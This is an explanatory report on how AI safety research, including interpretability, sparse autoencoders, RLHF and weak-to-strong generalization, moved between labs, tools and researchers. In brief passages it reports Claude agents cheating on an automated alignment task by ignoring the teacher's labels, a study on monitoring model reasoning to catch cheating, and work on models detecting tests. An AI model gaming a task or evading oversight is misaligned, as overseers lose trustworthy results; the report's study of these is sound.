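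A company may not train on the document it publishes. OpenAI wrote that o1 reasons about the company's internal policies, which may be more detailed than the Model Spec. In *STAR-1* (2025), researchers who wanted to use deliberative alignment complained that earlier studies had not provided concrete policies or datasets. They wrote their own policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the usage policies that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish for their customers. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 the policies with matching requests and had it write the reasoning. The resulting training set had about 1,000 examples.

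The STAR-1 researchers took a method from OpenAI's paper, rules from three companies' websites and reasoning from a Chinese model that anyone could download. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) later examined how weaker models learn this method from stronger ones, and traced some of the remaining unsafe behavior to the weaker models' original training.

STAR-1 is good evidence that outsiders reuse published rules, but the rules it used were short usage policies, not the Model Spec or Claude's constitution. It is hard to establish whether another developer has trained a model on either of these longer documents, because CC0 doesn't require credit and a company might not want to announce that it borrowed its model's values from a competitor.

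## Interpretability: a program carried by its founders and then taken up from papers and tools

Interpretability is easier to trace than constitution-style training, because its researchers publish most of their work and often say where an idea came from. Much of the field goes back to Chris Olah, who worked on it at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then Anthropic.

### From Google Brain to OpenAI to Anthropic

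At Google Brain, Olah studied what individual neurons in image-recognition models respond to. The main tool was feature visualization, in which a program starts with random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to make one neuron fire more strongly, until the picture shows something such as dog snouts or wheels. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described the method in 2017 in Distill, which Olah had started with Shan Carter as an online journal with interactive figures.

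Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018. By 2020 Schubert and Carter were there too, and the group began publishing its "Circuits" articles in Distill. In them, the group tried to explain the image model InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, along with the connections between them, which it called circuits. Olah then left with the people who founded Anthropic, but most of the Circuits team did not go with them.

| Researcher | Google Brain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Later |
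|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Shan Carter | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 2023 | – |
| Ludwig Schubert | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov | – | Yes | – | – |
| Nick Cammarata | – | Yes | – | Goodfire |
| Tom Henighan | – | Yes, on other research | Yes | – |
| Neel Nanda | – | – | Yes, until 2022 | DeepMind |

The first six people in the table wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which opened the Circuits series. Of the six, only Olah and Carter also co-wrote Anthropic's best-known interpretability paper of 2023. Olah therefore had to build a new team, mostly from people new to this kind of work.

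The vocabulary of features and circuits carried over, and so did the style of publishing. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits website looks a lot like Distill and prints comments by outside researchers, as Distill had. The technical work needed more rebuilding, because language models are transformers, which have parts that InceptionV1 lacks, and because words can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) started again with very small transformers. Nanda was one of its three lead authors.

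Olah's group brought an unsolved problem with them from OpenAI. Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and a famous one in InceptionV1 fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The group suspected superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 means "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 means "apple". Two concepts active together can look like a third, so the scheme works only when concepts rarely occur together.

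Anthropic first tried to train models whose neurons were readable from the start. A modified network called SoLU raised the share of neurons a person could quickly understand from 35% to 60%, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, but it may have hidden other concepts more deeply. Then Brian Chen of Anthropic trained models in which neurons mostly fired one at a time, and found that the neurons still had mixed meanings.

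*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained why training models to have sparse activations had failed to produce neurons that each represent one feature. Suppose an on-off neuron has to help predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If it fires for only one of them, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two unrelated tokens, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors a neuron that responds to both. Labs rarely publish failures in this much detail, and anyone who read the paper could skip the experiment.

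### How a sparse autoencoder works

The alternative was to leave the model alone and train a second, smaller network to untangle its activity. A sparse autoencoder takes a list **x** of neuron activities, turns it into a longer list **f** of feature strengths, and tries to rebuild **x** from those:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

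The matrices *W* and the constants **b** are what training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W_d* is one feature's direction, meaning the pattern of neuron activity that it stands for. Training reduces

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, so it penalizes using many features at once.

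Suppose two neurons have activities 3 and 4, and an autoencoder has three features. One feature represents the first neuron alone, one the second alone, and one both together in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8. The autoencoder could rebuild the activity exactly from the two single-neuron features, at strengths 3 and 4, or from the combined feature at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the combined feature. If that combination always appears in text about Korean, for example, a researcher can interpret the feature, though neither neuron alone would have revealed its meaning.

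The penalty also has the side effect of making the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of features. Lowering the combined feature's strength from 5 to 4.95, for example, adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. OpenAI and DeepMind both changed this part of the method when they adopted it.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on about 8 billion samples of activity from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and mostly studied a version with 4,096 features. Training them took a lot of practical know-how. Some features stopped firing early and never recovered, so at four points in training the team found features that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset them to fit inputs that the autoencoder handled badly. Resetting too often made training fail. The team also looked for a single number to measure an autoencoder's quality, but didn't find a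 satisfactory one.

But Anthropic published most of this in an appendix of advice for people who wanted to train their own sparse autoencoders. Training one also requires no labelers or vendor and, at this scale, little computing power, so a student with an open model could do it.

### Four groups in under a year

Students and independent researchers had published first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in mid-September, less than three weeks before Anthropic's paper. Its five authors were affiliated with small groups such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research, and none is known to have worked at a frontier lab. They used small Pythia models.

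This was not quite independent discovery. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had suggested dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as one possible answer to superposition. Lee Sharkey, then at the London startup Conjecture, and two colleagues followed this up and posted an interim report that December. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben partly replicated its results, and Sharkey joined them for the 2023 paper. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still trying several approaches in parallel.

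Both teams had read the same paper, and they were also in touch. In its acknowledgments, Anthropic thanks four of the rival paper's five authors, Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Aidan Ewart, for detailed comments. Within Anthropic, Trenton Bricken was the first to build sparse autoencoders and argue for them. He had studied sparse representations as a doctoral student at Harvard. The idea is older than his work and comes partly from neuroscience. Anthropic also thanks Bruno Olshausen, who helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s as a model of how the brain sees.

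Cunningham had already worked out the method in public when Anthropic hired him, whereas the move usually comes first. By May 2024 he was a co-author of Anthropic's paper applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. Its method kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, which avoids the shrinking caused by penalizing feature strengths. None of the nine authors is known to have come from Anthropic. One of them, Goh, had worked with Olah on Circuits and stayed at OpenAI after Olah left, so OpenAI still had some of the original program's experience. Several OpenAI researchers, including Cammarata, had also seen the new work early, when they commented on Anthropic's 2023 draft. Jan Leike,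 another of the nine, had left for Anthropic before the paper came out.

DeepMind seems at first to be the clearest case of a researcher bringing the technique from one organization to another. Nanda worked under Olah at Anthropic before leading DeepMind's interpretability team. At the end of July 2024, the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A feature in these autoencoders counts only if its activation passes a learned threshold, which is another way to avoid shrinking the activations.

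Nanda left Anthropic in 2022, before its sparse autoencoders worked, and learned of the results as an outsider who was shown a draft. His replication, published alongside Anthropic's paper, found that a significant share of the features in another one-layer model were readable. It also found that more than half the features rarely fired, and that nearly all of those detected the same thing. Nanda probably brought DeepMind the conviction that this kind of work was worth a team's time, along with the personal ties that got him the draft early. DeepMind already had interpretability researchers, so even that contribution is hard to measure.

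### Why DeepMind gave the method lower priority

In March 2025 Nanda's team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. It had tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, particularly on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The probe was also much simpler to build. The team still thought autoencoders might help researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for.

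The change had gone further by that December, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They wrote that the team now chose problems that mattered directly for the safety of advanced AI and checked its progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had been influenced by some of Anthropic's published work, which had examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study whether the model could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic's team had made ambitious reverse-engineering famous, and its later work partly influenced DeepMind's move away from that goal.

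Anthropic's team took another year to announce a similar change. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year from fully decomposing models toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and Anthropic needed to investigate real cases of misbehavior. DeepMind's example may have influenced the shift, but these reasons would be enough to explain it.

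Neither lab has abandoned sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a new variety from the company's fellowship program for outside researchers.

### Tools, training programs and a startup

Nanda may have had more influence through software than through his role at DeepMind. At Anthropic he had used Garcon, an unpublished internal tool for looking inside models. After leaving, he tried to do research alone and found the public tools frustrating, so he wrote TransformerLens, a free library that lets a user read and change a model's internal activity with a few lines of code. He wrote in the library's documentation that Garcon had inspired it. He took none of Anthropic's code, but his move led to a similar tool that anyone could download.

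Nanda also became a mentor at MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* illustrates how easy it had become to start doing interpretability research. For that project, an applicant to his group spent about 20 hours using TransformerLens on Gemma 2 and found that some limited kinds of analysis worked on ordinary neurons without an autoencoder.

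Some of the students' methods then reached the labs. In MATS, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied transcoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder uses a small number of readable features to predict a layer of neurons' output from its input, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the activity it is given. Researchers can then follow features from layer to layer without working through thousands of neurons. In 2025 Anthropic built its circuit-tracing method on an extended version of the transcoder.

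Researchers also moved between the same organizations. Callum McDougall, for example, worked with Nanda in MATS, then on Anthropic's interpretability paper about Claude 3 Sonnet, and by 2025 was on Nanda's team at DeepMind.

Anthropic released open circuit-tracing tools in May 2025. Within months, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, which runs the website Neuronpedia. There is little point in asking which organization a technique spread to when five of them write up their results together.

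Improvements can also go back and forth quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Someone posted an improved version, the R-lens, on LessWrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then added that improvement to a further version, the J++ lens, and released the code. No one had to change jobs to make these improvements, though Anthropic's fellowship being open to outsiders helped.

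Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024, brought together people from several of these organizations. Tom McGrath, a co-founder, came from DeepMind, Cammarata from OpenAI and Sharkey from Apollo Research. The company began with its recruits' old method, sparse autoencoders, and its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes one trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. By March 2026 its researchers had moved on to studying the geometry of a model's internal activity, and they explained why on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026). That autumn some of them went back to single neurons.

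Larger companies can also get this expertise without hiring researchers one by one. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. OpenAI considered buying it, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work on OpenAI's premises to evaluate its models.

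### Back to single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to move away from neurons. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of what he calls neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, often with related offshoots, and about another 7% had two related jobs. In 2023 a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools.

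According to Cammarata, a neuron usually comes to respond to additional, related patterns as it learns. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", later picked up "diy" as well, and eventually fired for "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. A researcher who sees only the finished neuron might think it responds to an arbitrary mixture of text.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave fuller measurements on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialist sections raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

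Thirteen days later, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name John in both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. In *Part 2*, neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

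Some researchers think Cammarata claimed too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Someone may therefore understand every neuron in a list of thousands and still not know what the model is doing.

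Anthropic could not have copied Goodfire's paper in thirteen days, and even the weeks since Cammarata's essay were probably too short to produce two posts with this many experiments. The two groups used different models and different tests, so their results support each other. But their work was not fully independent, because both were responding to the same papers from Olah's groups, and both had AI agents, which earlier researchers lacked, to do the tedious work of inspecting neurons.

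In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that had continued to study neurons, including one by Arora and Wu and another by two contributors to the joint circuit-tracing report. "Independent discovery" is too strong a term, because the question came from a shared earlier source and the newer evidence was already published. Better models and cheap agents made the question worth revisiting at about the same time.

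The belief that interpreting individual neurons was hopeless had spread mostly in writing, which complicates the idea that papers do little to pass on judgment. Researchers who had never worked with Olah accepted it and spent years on autoencoders. They had decent reasons, since Bricken and colleagues had scored the typical neuron in their small model at 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But one of the founding examples was weaker than readers could have known. *Zoom In* showed a single circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and readers had no way to know whether the team had found others. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now writes that it was the only one he ever saw.

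## Whole-team departures as carriers of research agendas

When Chris Olah took his interpretability program from OpenAI to Anthropic, almost none of the people who had worked on it went with him. But he left with engineers who could train large models, managers who would control the new company's budget, and colleagues who already agreed that the work mattered. A researcher who joins an established company alone depends on it already having such people.

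Some know-how exists only in the way people divide their work. In an RLHF project, one person may write the labelers' instructions while another trains the reward model and a third maintains the reinforcement learning code. None of them could run the whole project alone, but each knows whom to ask. A group that moves together keeps this division of work, along with habits such as reading samples before trusting a score. It has also settled many arguments about which ideas deserve a year's work. If its leaders come too, they may have the authority to hire people and assign computing power at the new organization.

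Some evidence from finance suggests that moving together helps. Boris Groysberg and two colleagues found that star stock analysts usually performed worse after changing employers, especially if they moved to weaker firms or without teammates. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI researchers, and people who move together may be the ones who already worked unusually well together.

### The group that founded Anthropic

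On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development. In an interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk, *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, his sister Daniela counted seven people who left at first, including the two of them, and said others followed soon after. At least 11 OpenAI employees had joined Anthropic by the time it raised its first $124 million in 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

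The people who left came from several parts of OpenAI. Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a LessWrong thread from the time, pieced together the names from tweets and LinkedIn profiles. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Sam McCandlish had worked on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, Jack Clark had been policy director, and Amanda Askell had also been on the policy team.

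The team that had done most of the work on RLHF did not move to Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI and now at the Alignment Research Center, pointed this out in August 2022 in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI's main alignment group outside interpretability had seven members, who had all co-written the 2020 summarization paper. When Hilton wrote, four were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. The group's leader, Paul Christiano, had left for nonprofit work. Dario Amodei also co-wrote the paper, but as head of research he was not one of the seven.

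Hilton was partly defending his employer, and two of OpenAI's top executives had reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 he added a note that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI, and warned that the company and its leaders tended to make misleading statements. But the count is easy to check against the paper's author list. People who replied to the post accepted the count but objected to the impression it gave. They wrote that many OpenAI employees who cared about safety had engineering or policy jobs, and that a good number of those had followed Amodei. The alignment team had also lost its leader and two executives who had overseen it or helped set its direction.

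Most of the people who had worked with labelers and reward models every day stayed at OpenAI or went somewhere other than Anthropic. Anthropic got people who had co-written the early RLHF papers and knew what the method could do, along with people who could build large models and decide what to spend on them. It therefore started with the idea of RLHF and the judgment that it was worth pursuing, but with only part of the practical knowledge needed to make it work.

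That seems to have delayed Anthropic very little. It described its RLHF assistant within 16 months of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had a working method and most of the original team, yet took 18 months to get from the summarization paper to InstructGPT. The comparison is rough, because companies choose when to publish and OpenAI had given customers early versions of InstructGPT well before the paper. Still, Anthropic evidently didn't need the original team, since it had the published work and its founders could contact former colleagues.

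Anthropic could not have got a 52-billion-parameter model to train from an RLHF paper. Its founders had experience building such models and agreed on why a safety-minded company should do so. In heuristi.ca's *Building Anthropic*, a transcript of a conversation among the co-founders, one of them recalls that the scaling research at OpenAI was part of the safety team that Dario Amodei had started. The team thought that forecasting AI's progress would help people take safety seriously. Many researchers elsewhere would have disputed that safety work required training ever larger models, but Anthropic's founders already agreed that it did when they started the company.

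The departures also affected OpenAI's research, though unevenly. Hilton wrote that most interpretability research there stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team stayed, but most of them moved to other work. Alignment research continued, and Hilton counted about 30 alignment researchers there by August 2022. Both groups had lost their leader, but OpenAI soon hired Jan Leike to lead the alignment team. A new leader may have mattered more than the number of skilled people who stayed. RLHF was also improving OpenAI's products, which may have helped alignment research continue, while interpretability had no such use.

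### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team's best-known paper appeared that December.

RLHF depends on people who can recognize a good answer. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody may be able to tell whether the code is safe. No such model existed to test in 2023, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

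They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. The share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

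$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, would score 0.

There is reason to hope for more than 0, because a large model may have learned most of what a task requires during pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about 10 million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

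| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often over 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest teacher | Rewarding the student's confidence raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Training a series of models, each one teaching the next larger one |
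| Predicting preferences in ChatGPT's reward-model data | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text without labels, though a large gap remained |

The confidence method discourages the student from learning its teacher's mistakes. It adds a second term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(\text{student},\,\text{teacher's label}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\text{student},\,\text{student's own answer})$$

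CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the target. Suppose the teacher assigns a 30% probability to the answer being yes, and the student assigns 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 30%. The new term treats the student's answer as a definite yes, or 100%. With α at 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%, so the student can keep disagreeing with the teacher. This helps when the student is usually right, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training with smaller students.

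Results were weakest on the reward-model data, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They also gave two reasons the real problem might be harder than their experiment. A future model may imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated a small model's errors, because it will have read so much human writing. The student models had also seen human-level answers to similar tasks during pretraining, but a superhuman model will have seen few superhuman answers.

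Outsiders could take up this research more easily than RLHF because it needs no labelers, it works with any pair of models of different sizes, and OpenAI released code for it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared five months later. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also found that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student overfit to them, as Burns and colleagues had seen in experiments.

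### Where the Superalignment agenda went

The first of those theory papers came out in May 2024, the month Leike and Sutskever resigned and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The team had the skills and the shared judgment but did not control the budget, and OpenAI had never given it the resources it had promised, according to Lazzaro (2024) in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*.

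Later that month, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". Researchers rarely say so plainly that they are taking an agenda to a competitor. The new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", the last of which means using AI systems to do alignment research.

The Superalignment team did not move as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained by August. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who wrote the weak-to-strong paper with Sutskever and others, went to Anthropic. Leo Gao stayed at OpenAI and led the sparse autoencoder paper that OpenAI published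 that June.

OpenAI continued part of the agenda. That summer it published two more papers on scalable oversight. In one, researchers trained a model to point out bugs in code, and in the other, they trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Leike co-wrote both, so they were partly the old team's unfinished work. In 2025 Gao and Bowen Baker, another co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, helped write an OpenAI study on catching a model cheating by monitoring its written reasoning. A weaker model did the monitoring, so the problem was similar, but the approach was different.

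The clearest continuation at Anthropic came in April 2026, when *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* combined all three topics Leike had listed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. The goal was to raise PGR, the measure from the OpenAI paper. The teacher and student were both small open models from Alibaba's Qwen series, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

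Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the Claude agents reached 0.97, for about $18,000. Their best method also did well on new kinds of tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it made no significant difference. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they caught.

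Anthropic later used the same approach on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the chosen tests. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

Leike and Kirchner wrote the weak-to-strong study at Anthropic with three co-authors. The first two listed authors, Jiaxin Wen and Liang Qiu, had not worked on OpenAI's paper, so new colleagues had taken up the research. They could have done so without Leike, because the original paper and code were public. Anthropic had published research on scalable oversight in 2022, so Leike joined existing work on that topic.

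The agenda therefore split. Both companies continued with scalable oversight, academics developed the theory of weak-to-strong generalization, and the combined program continued mainly at Anthropic. Leike brought Anthropic a commitment to keep working on these three topics together. He did not need to bring the idea or the code. Anthropic gave him a team, which was still measuring its progress by PGR two years later.

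### Thinking Machines Lab

John Schulman also went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, with much less visible effect. Fortune (2024) reported in August that his departure left only three of OpenAI's 11 founders at the company. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on technical work. About six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, launched in February 2025 with several other former OpenAI staff. In a public post quoted in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he called the new opportunity "extremely compelling".

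Schulman had led the invention of PPO and the team that built ChatGPT, so he probably had as much unwritten knowledge of RLHF as anyone. But Anthropic had already used RLHF for more than two years, and it publishes so little about how it trains Claude that outsiders can't tell whether he improved the training.

Thinking Machines had to build everything from scratch and sold some of what it built. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open models on the company's computers, and the free example code includes all three steps of RLHF. Customers can use some of this group's know-how without hiring any of them. They can learn settings from the code more easily than they can learn how to run a large labeling operation, which was a big part of the work at OpenAI.

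The founding group began to break up within a year. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. In July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Weng said the job had affected her health and that she wanted a more focused role. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that she rejoined OpenAI days later to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. By September Tulloch was leaving Meta too, having stayed until the company launched its new Muse models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

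When a team scatters like this, each person keeps their own skills but the division of work disappears. Someone who knew which colleague could fix a failing training run now has to find out who can do it at the new company. Axios similarly argued that research depends on trust and long-lasting teams, but gave no measurements. Smaller partnerships can survive. Zoph and Metz both moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2022, and later to Thinking Machines and back to OpenAI. A pair that has worked together at three companies presumably doesn't have to start again at each one.

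Despite the departures, Thinking Machines finished Inkling, its first open model, and released it a few days before Weng announced her exit, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026). By then three co-founders had left, and Weng had been on sick leave for part of the final work on the model. The effect on projects the founders would have started next is much harder to observe.

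### OpenAI's safety departures in 2026

Most of Weng's team stayed at OpenAI when she left in late 2024. She had started the safety systems group after the release of GPT-4 and expanded it to more than 80 people. Johannes Heidecke, who had been at the company since 2021, had already taken over the group before she left. The people who tested and trained the models therefore kept working together under a leader who knew them.

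Heidecke left too, in July 2026. OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations, and the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mia (Amelia) Glaese was the first author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper. When she moved to OpenAI, she could have brought only her own share of DeepMind's experience. As vice president of research and safety, she now has the kind of authority over people and priorities that the Superalignment team lacked.

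Other people left one at a time. Andrea Vallone went to Anthropic in January, and researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). TechBriefly (2026) connected OpenAI's losses early in the year with its shift from research toward products, after a December 2025 memo from Sam Altman had made improving ChatGPT urgent. By July several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). Even if they all came from the same team, they would have arrived months apart and joined groups that already had their own ways of working. Anthropic would gain what each of them knew, but they would find it harder to recreate the team they had left.

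## Movement between companies, nonprofits and government institutes

Some researchers leave frontier labs for nonprofits or government institutes. These organizations don't train frontier models, so they have little use for the settings of a PPO run, but they can use an idea, a way of testing models, or a view about which problems matter. One such idea is debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving has worked on debate at two companies and a government institute, and has now taken it to a nonprofit.

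### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to hear the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to dispute, rather than every argument about every destination. This method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

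The argument that debate is powerful comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with a fast program, *H*, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. *H* reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements, then answers yes or no.

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Problems this covers | Similar training |
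|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) says yes | P: a computer can solve them quickly | Imitating human answers |
| One | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) say yes | NP: a computer can check a solution quickly | Learning from human preferences |
| Two | Some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) say yes, whatever the reply *y* | Σ₂P, one level above NP | A two-round game |
| As many as the question needs, within a polynomial limit | The first debater can win against every possible reply | PSPACE: a computer can solve them with limited memory, however long it takes | Full debate |

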